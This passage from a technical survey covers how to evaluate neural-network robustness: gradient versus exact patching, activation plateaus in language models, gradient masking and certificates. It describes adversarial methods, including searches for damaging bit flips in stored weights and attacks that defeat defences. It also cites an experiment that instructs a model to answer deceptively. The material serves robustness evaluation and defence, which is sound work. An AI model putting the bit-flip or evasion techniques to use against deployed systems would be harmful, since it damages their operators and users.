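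These results concern only ranking. Kramár and colleagues state that they have no evidence on how closely the predicted sizes match the true ones. The ranking was also notably worse on one task when they reversed the experiment by copying activations from the original prompt into a run on the other prompt, and they could not explain why.

They also offer a way to estimate how large an effect the shortlist could have missed. The evaluator patches random subsets of the components outside the shortlist, then compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of subsets that don't. This gives an upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect, assuming that the effects of components roughly add up. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component is off by the sum of its interactions times the share of components patched, which is why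 small subsets (1% or 3% of components) worked better than larger ones.

Later comparisons show that agreement between attribution patching and activation patching varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For GR00T N1.7, the two methods' scores had a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.972. For π0.5 under one type of perturbation, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect where activation patching measured a negative effect. It also underestimated effects by more in later layers.

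The cause of such errors is still unclear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, is responsible. It compared GPT-2 Small with a version retrained to work without normalisation, patching the whole residual stream between layers, where attribution patching is known to do badly. Removing the normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate. Kramár and colleagues had already suggested exact patching for components as large as whole layers, since a large change is more likely to have a nonlinear effect.

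Attribution patching's errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. Errors on one set of prompts also correlated strongly with errors on another, so measuring a few components exactly could correct much of the ranking on new prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to the prediction. Its method screens all components with little compute, then flags and corrects those whose estimates look unreliable. This improved the recovery of important attention heads on two standard tasks.

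### Removing features with large gradients

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used one with 16,384 features to find which features control the answers of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and measured its output as the score of "True" minus the score of "False".

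One study ranked features by the average size of the output's derivative with respect to each feature's activation, and separately by alignment with a probe, a linear formula fitted to detect from the activations whether a statement is true. It then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output, counting activation | 17.6% |
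| High in both the gradient and the probe ranking | 12.1% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The gradient ranking is clearly better than chance, but removing its top features flips less than a third as many answers as removing the best set. Tiwari and colleagues suggest several reasons, including nonlinearity, effects with the wrong sign, and features that are almost inactive in practice.

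Inactivity is the easiest of these explanations to check with arithmetic. Removing a feature with activation f changes it by −f, so the first-order prediction is −f times the derivative. A feature with derivative 5 and activation 0.1 has a predicted effect of size 0.5, while one with derivative 1 and activation 4 has a predicted effect of size 4. In this experiment the gradient ranking was almost unrelated to feature activation (correlation 0.07), so many of the top 16 may have had little activation to remove. The experiment shows that the gradient alone is a poor guide to which features to delete. It does not test the full first-order prediction, because none of the five sets was chosen using the derivative times the activation.

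Averaging the size of the derivative also discards its sign. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features that ranked high on both lists, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126 because the last features removed pushed the output in the opposite direction.

When an attacker can add a fixed amount to any feature, active or not, the gradient alone is the right first-order score, and deleting features is not a suitable way to test it.

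### Activation plateaus

Small changes to a language model's activations often have little effect on its output, while larger ones change it abruptly. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed the residual stream near the start of GPT-2 Small by rotating the last token's activation in random directions, keeping its length constant. They measured the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its length.

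A flat start alone proves little, because KL divergence is lowest at zero perturbation and so has zero gradient there in any smooth model. Stronger evidence comes from artificial starting points, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations. When these were perturbed, the output began to change immediately. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the model corrects small errors, which it would need to do if it stores more features than it has dimensions and those features interfere with one another. They warn that there may be simpler explanations.

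Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar behaviour in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the activation after the first layer in 50 steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. Between prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed almost constant, jumped, then stayed almost constant again. Between similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate.

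The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights had almost none. The larger the model, then, the more the gradient at a real activation may understate the effect of a large change. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus to the MLPs. In GPT-2 Large, holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The plateaus also remained in a version without layer normalisation.

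The norm of each MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, spiked at the boundary between plateaus. A derivative can therefore detect the sensitive region, but only if the evaluator computes it in that region and not just at the original activation.

The measured effect of a finite perturbation also depends on the activation it starts from. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them. An evaluator who starts from such activations could overestimate how easily small changes affect the model in normal use.

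The effect of the perturbation's direction is less certain. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported that moving towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then developed a better baseline for random directions, and Heimersheim now thinks baseline effects may explain much of the difference.

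Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, revisited the question in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B. They used pairs of matching prompts to build directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, then measured the angle at which the output left the plateau. If only the size of a perturbation mattered, the output would leave the plateau at the same angle for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions as for either one alone. They describe departures from this with an exponent p, which equals 2 when there is no departure. They found that p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones.

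The formula implies that a mixture of two equally sensitive directions must go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone to have the same effect, measured by the sine of the angle. With p = 2.3 this is only 5% further, so the result matters more for theories of how models store features than for an attacker. Individual directions differed far more, with predictions changing up to 70 times as much along the most responsive direction as along the least responsive.

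### Weights and hardware faults

Attackers can sometimes flip the bits that store a model's weights, and hardware faults can flip them by accident, so researchers look for the few flips that would do the most damage. Rakin, He and Fan introduced a widely used search in 2019. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the stored bits on a small batch of data, and shortlists the most promising bits in each layer. For each layer, it then flips the shortlisted bits, measures the loss, and restores the original values. The search keeps the flips in the layer where the loss was highest, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Researchers have since applied similar searches to language models.

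As with replacing words, the gradient norm alone is a poor guide, because flipping a given bit moves a weight in only one direction and by a fixed amount. In the usual 8-bit format for whole numbers from −128 to 127, flipping any single bit of 127 lowers the value. If the loss rises with that weight, then to first order no single flip will raise the loss, however large the gradient.

Measuring the loss is just as important, because flipping a bit can change a weight enormously. In bfloat16, a common format for language models, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The gradient at 0.5 can't reliably predict the effect of such a large change.

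*Weight Patching* (2026) uses the same combination to find which weights carry an ability. It inserts the weights of individual attention heads or neurons into another model and measures the effect, or estimates that effect from a gradient. Across six tasks, the gradient estimate found a substantial fraction of the top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons identified by exact patching. The estimate was faster but did not save memory, and the paper recommends it for screening, not as a substitute for exact patching.

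### Random changes to one layer at a time

A simple way to compare layers is to add random noise to the weights of one layer, measure the loss, restore the weights and move on to the next. The result depends on how the evaluator sets the noise size.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's n weights. As with inputs, an attacker who can move the weights by an ℓ2 distance ε can raise the loss by up to ε‖g‖₂, to first order. A random step of the same length typically changes the loss by only ε‖g‖₂/√n, because the step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The table compares a layer with a million weights and a gradient norm of 10 with a layer of 10,000 weights and a gradient norm of 2.

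| First-order change in the loss | 1,000,000 weights | 10,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction, length 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Typical random direction, length 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Typical random noise, 0.001 per weight | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The larger layer is more vulnerable to the attacker, but random noise of equal total length in each layer makes the smaller one appear more vulnerable. Noise of equal size per weight gives the correct order here, because its typical effect is proportional to ‖g‖₂.

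Because of curvature, random noise and worst-case perturbations can rank even layers of equal size differently. Near the end of training the average gradient is often small, so the second-order term matters more. The damage from random noise then depends on the average eigenvalue of the Hessian, while an attacker can choose the direction with the largest. Suppose two layers have 10,000 weights each. In the first, one eigenvalue is 1,000 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.1. In the second, every eigenvalue is 1. For perturbations of the same size, random noise does ten times as much damage to the second layer, but the worst direction does a thousand times as much damage to the first.

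A component's position in the network is not a reliable guide to its weakness either. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (Wan, Mu and Kaski, 2026) gives an error bound for graph neural networks that multiplies terms from successive layers, which suggests that instability in early layers can grow. If five later layers each multiply a change by up to 1.5, the change can grow to about 7.6 times its original size. But this is an upper limit, and the plateaus in language models show that later layers can also suppress small changes.

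Random noise gives a fair estimate of how well a layer tolerates accidental errors of the same kind, such as rounding. As with attacks on inputs, a layer that breaks under noise is vulnerable, but one that survives may still be vulnerable to an attacker. Testing more random samples hardly helps, because with a million weights the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.001, and a cosine of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero. Only a search that uses the gradient or the measured loss is likely to find the damaging direction.

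## How should an evaluator measure and combine the two?

Gradients are cheap to compute, so an evaluator can use them to choose the tests and then score the results by realised changes.

### A combined procedure

1. State what the attacker can change, the norm, the budget and the output to track. A margin computed from raw scores is usually better than a loss.
2. Compute the gradient of that output. Multiply the size of each entry by the largest change the attacker can make to that feature.
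3. Shortlist the features with the largest products.
4. Change each shortlisted feature by a concrete amount within the budget and record the realised change. Do the same for a random sample of the other features.
5. Search for the worst joint perturbation over all features, since features that matter only in combination can have zero gradients. Use several starting points and at least one attack that needs no gradients.
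6. Repeat the measurements at several budgets. At each one, report the rank correlation between predicted and realised changes, and estimate how many damaging features the shortlist missed.

The joint search provides the ranking for whole models, and it should also cover several budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 defended image classifiers with attacks that look for the smallest perturbation needed to change the prediction. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied.

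One proposal is to rank models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. This area equals the average flipping distance, counting misclassified inputs as zero, so a few very robust inputs can make up for many weak ones. For example, a model with half its inputs flipping at 2/255 and half at 12/255 ranks above a model whose inputs all flip at 6/255, even though an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can flip half of the first model's inputs and none of the second's. The full curve is more useful to an evaluator who knows roughly what attackers can do.

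### The cost for 1,000 features

The table gives the cost for one input, with one trial change per feature.

| Measurement | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient for all features | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Top 5% of features, one at a time | 50 forward |
| Random sample of 50 other features | 50 forward |
| All features, one at a time, plus the original input | 1,001 forward |
| All pairs of features | 499,500 forward |
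| Joint search with Scionis and colleagues' attacks | 4,000 to 12,000, forward and backward |

Computing the gradient and testing the shortlist and random sample takes 102 passes in total, about a tenth as many as testing every feature. Trying each feature in both directions roughly doubles the number of passes for the single-feature tests. At 1,000 forward passes per second, testing all pairs of features would take over eight minutes for one input and almost six days for 1,000 inputs. Testing only the 1,225 pairs within the shortlist is practical, but it misses pairs whose features have small gradients and a large joint effect.

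With only 1,000 features, testing each one separately takes less compute than the joint search, so an evaluator could skip the shortlist. The shortlist becomes necessary for models with millions of internal components.

### Estimating what the shortlist misses

Testing the shortlist shows how many of its features are false alarms. The evaluator uses the random sample to estimate how many damaging features have small gradients, because those features are not on the shortlist.

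Suppose 30 of the 50 shortlisted features move the output by more than the evaluator can tolerate, and so do 2 of the 50 features sampled from the other 950. Each sampled feature represents 19 features outside the shortlist, so the shortlist missed an estimated 38 features and found only 30 of about 68. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 130 missed features.

Even if an evaluator samples 50 features and finds none damaging, up to 53 of the other 950 could still be damaging at 95% confidence. Sampling 300 lowers that limit to 7.

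The rank correlation should also account for how the features were sampled. Shortlisted features make up half of the 100 measured features but only 5% of all features, so an evaluator should either weight the shortlisted and other features by their shares of the total or compute Kendall's τ on a separate random sample of all features.

### Worst-case, random or realistic perturbations

Worst-case perturbations are suited to testing against a deliberate attacker, and random noise to testing against accidental errors such as rounding. If the evaluator knows what is likely to change the input, such as a drifting sensor or a spelling mistake, perturbations that imitate its effect are more realistic than either.

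The gradient score should match the kind of perturbation being tested. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the first-order prediction is ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient. If each input changes independently by a uniform random amount between −ε and ε, the typical change in the output is ε‖g‖₂/√3. For realistic errors with mean zero, it is √(gᵀΣg), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the errors vary together. Suppose the output has slopes of 1 and −1 with respect to two sensors, and each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The output typically moves by 0.14 if the errors are independent, but it doesn't move if they are always equal, because they cancel.

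Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a small adversarial perturbation for each vulnerable image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to several times its ℓ2 length. The last three columns give the share of vulnerable images whose classification changed under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations. The ImageNet networks classified images into 1,000 classes. The other networks distinguished two classes at a time, and their figures are medians over several pairs.

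| Test images | Vulnerable to attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

They explain the gap with a theorem about a flat decision boundary at distance r from the input. A random point from a ball of radius R around the input crosses the boundary with probability at most

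½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2),

where d is the number of input values. This falls exponentially with d because nearly all random directions are almost parallel to the boundary.

For CIFAR-10 and R = 10r, the bound is about 10⁻⁷, so 2,000 tries should flip at most 0.02% of images, but the measured share was 40.57%. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or they are closer than the attack estimated. The theorem explains why noise is inefficient, but it greatly understates how often large noise succeeded in these experiments.

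*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 229 models by probabilistic robustness, the probability that a correct prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-18 scored 97.64% under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. A version trained on PGD examples scored 99.63% under the noise and had 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training on uniform noise raised the noise score to 99.12% but left AutoAttack accuracy at 0%.

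The two scores can rank models in nearly opposite orders. Across the seven versions of this network trained with adversarial examples, Kendall's τ between the noise score and AutoAttack accuracy is −0.76. But those seven noise scores all lie between 99.27% and 99.68%, so small errors could change their order. The noise scores also exclude images that the model misclassifies without noise, whereas AutoAttack accuracy counts them as failures.

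### Checking the gradient with finite differences

Software can compute a gradient incorrectly, for example when a developer writes a custom backward pass. A central difference checks the slope along a direction v using two nearby points:

(f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h.

This estimate has two sources of error. Truncation error comes from the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion and grows with h². Rounding error comes from storing f with limited precision, and it grows as h shrinks because the formula divides by h. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its value, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The table shows both errors for f = eᵗ at t = 0, where the true slope is 1.

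| Step h | Truncation error, about h²/6 | Rounding error, up to u/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0000006 |
| 0.004 | 0.000003 | 0.000015 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000000002 | 0.0006 |
| 0.000001 | negligible | 0.06 |

Balancing h² against u/h gives a step near the cube root of u, about 0.004 relative to the scale of the input. Deep networks accumulate rounding errors over many operations, so trying several steps around this value is sensible. In bfloat16, u is 2⁻⁸ and the best step is about 0.16, which is too coarse for a useful check, so the evaluator should switch to higher precision first.

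If the gradient matches a finite difference at a small step, this confirms the derivative at x, but the function may behave differently at the attacker's budget. For example, in the middle of a flat part of Goodfellow's staircase, the gradient and a central difference with h = 0.0001 are both zero, but the central difference with h = 0.1 is 1. This change comes from the shape of the function, not a software error. The evaluator therefore needs a separate test at the full budget, where a mismatch measures nonlinearity.

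A diagnostic in *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) illustrates the limits of such checks. DRIFT is a defence that passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, before an ordinary classifier. Training makes the filters' gradients point in different directions, so an attacker gets conflicting signals. To rule out masking, Guesmi and Shafique compared the loss gradient of a defended vision transformer with central differences along random directions of ℓ2 length 1. The median gradient norm was 1.67, and the median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008 at steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

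This mismatch is substantial compared with the slopes the check should verify. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a gradient of norm 1.67 has a median slope of only about 0.003 along a random direction. The mismatch stayed roughly constant as the step size shrank, whereas truncation error would have fallen a hundredfold at each smaller step and rounding error would have grown tenfold. A more likely cause is that the check computed the gradient as if the filters left the image unchanged.

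The diagnostic shows that the gradients neither vanish nor explode, and it gives no sign of sudden jumps in the loss close to the images. It does not show that the gradient points in a useful direction. It also does not test perturbations as large as the attacker's budget allows, since changing every pixel by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, over 600 times the diagnostic's largest step.

Guesmi and Shafique's attack results are more informative. Their attack averages the gradient over random draws of the filters. Increasing the number of draws per step from 5 to 10 to 20 lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 from 57.62% to 44.39% to 38.57%. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so the true robust accuracy is probably lower. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could also compute the exact average over all of them.

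### Warning signs of masked gradients

Boenisch and colleagues list seven properties to expect of a model with useful gradients. An evaluator should suspect masking if any of them fails:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can.
- A gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one.
- Perturbations made on a similar model work better than those made on the model itself.
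- More attack steps do not raise a success rate that is still below 100%.
- A larger budget does not raise it either.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs.

A badly tuned attack can produce the same signs, so the evaluator should first check the attack's step size and number of steps. A model can pass all seven tests and still have vulnerabilities that the attacks missed.

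These tests mostly give yes-or-no answers. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) looked for scores that measure how severe the masking is and take little compute. It compared five candidates on 25 CIFAR-10 networks with the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks, which tends to be large when the gradient at the original image is misleading. The two that worked best were the cosine between the FGSM perturbation and the one found by ten steps of PGD, and PGD collinearity, which is the average cosine between the perturbations at successive PGD steps. Both are close to 1 if the first gradient already points in the right direction. The table shows six of the networks, with attack budgets of 8/255.

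| Network | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine | PGD collinearity | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normal training | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.068 |
| Trained on FGSM, budget 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.742 |
| Trained on PGD, budget 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
| CURE | 40.5% | 33.5% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.012 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.021 |
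| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.022 |

Gomes suspected two published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, of masking, and both cosines separate them from the nine other published defences he tested. Adversarial Interpolation also kept 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit on the perturbation, which is a warning sign. The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate under FGSM at 16/255 (88.5%) than at 8/255 (77.0%), which is another warning sign.

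The gradient norm correlated with masking too, but masked networks tended to have larger gradients, not smaller ones.

The cosines do not distinguish a masked network from an undefended one. The normally trained ResNet-18 has the lowest values in the table, although nobody claims it is robust. A low cosine therefore indicates that single gradients are unreliable, and is evidence of masking only when someone claims the network is robust. Gomes adds that the scores depend on the architecture, so the evaluator needs a trustworthy robust network of the same type for comparison. All his reported accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests he tested only about 200 images.

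### What certificates add and cost

A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For example, a model with 45% certified accuracy and 55% accuracy under attack has a true robust accuracy between 45% and 55%. One model is certain to be more robust than another if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack, at the same norm and budget.

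Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into a widely used certificate in 2019, replaces a classifier's decision with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the leading class wins with probability p under normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.64.

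The evaluator has to estimate p from samples, which limits the distance they can certify. If about 5,100 noisy copies all receive the same class, they can certify a distance of 3σ with 99.9% confidence. Certifying 6σ would take about 7 billion copies. Longer distances therefore require more noise, which makes the image harder to classify.

Sutton and colleagues object that certification with random noise is inefficient in high dimensions because damaging samples are rare. Smoothing can avoid this problem, but only with very large noise. To certify a distance r = 3σ on an ImageNet photograph, the noise needs a total length of about 129r, far beyond the tenfold noise in their experiments.

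Certified accuracy also falls quickly with distance. Guesmi and Shafique quote certified accuracies for a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet of 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, 45% at 1 and 20% at 3. They report 65.13%, 55.34% and 27.45% for DRIFT, but these are accuracies under attack, which they warn are not equivalent to certified accuracies. The comparison does not show which is more robust, because a stronger attack could lower DRIFT's figures and the smoothed network may be more robust than its certificates prove.

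Even the certificate at distance 3 does not cover an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 4/255, whose perturbations can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so it does not hold if a developer deploys the original network without the noise.
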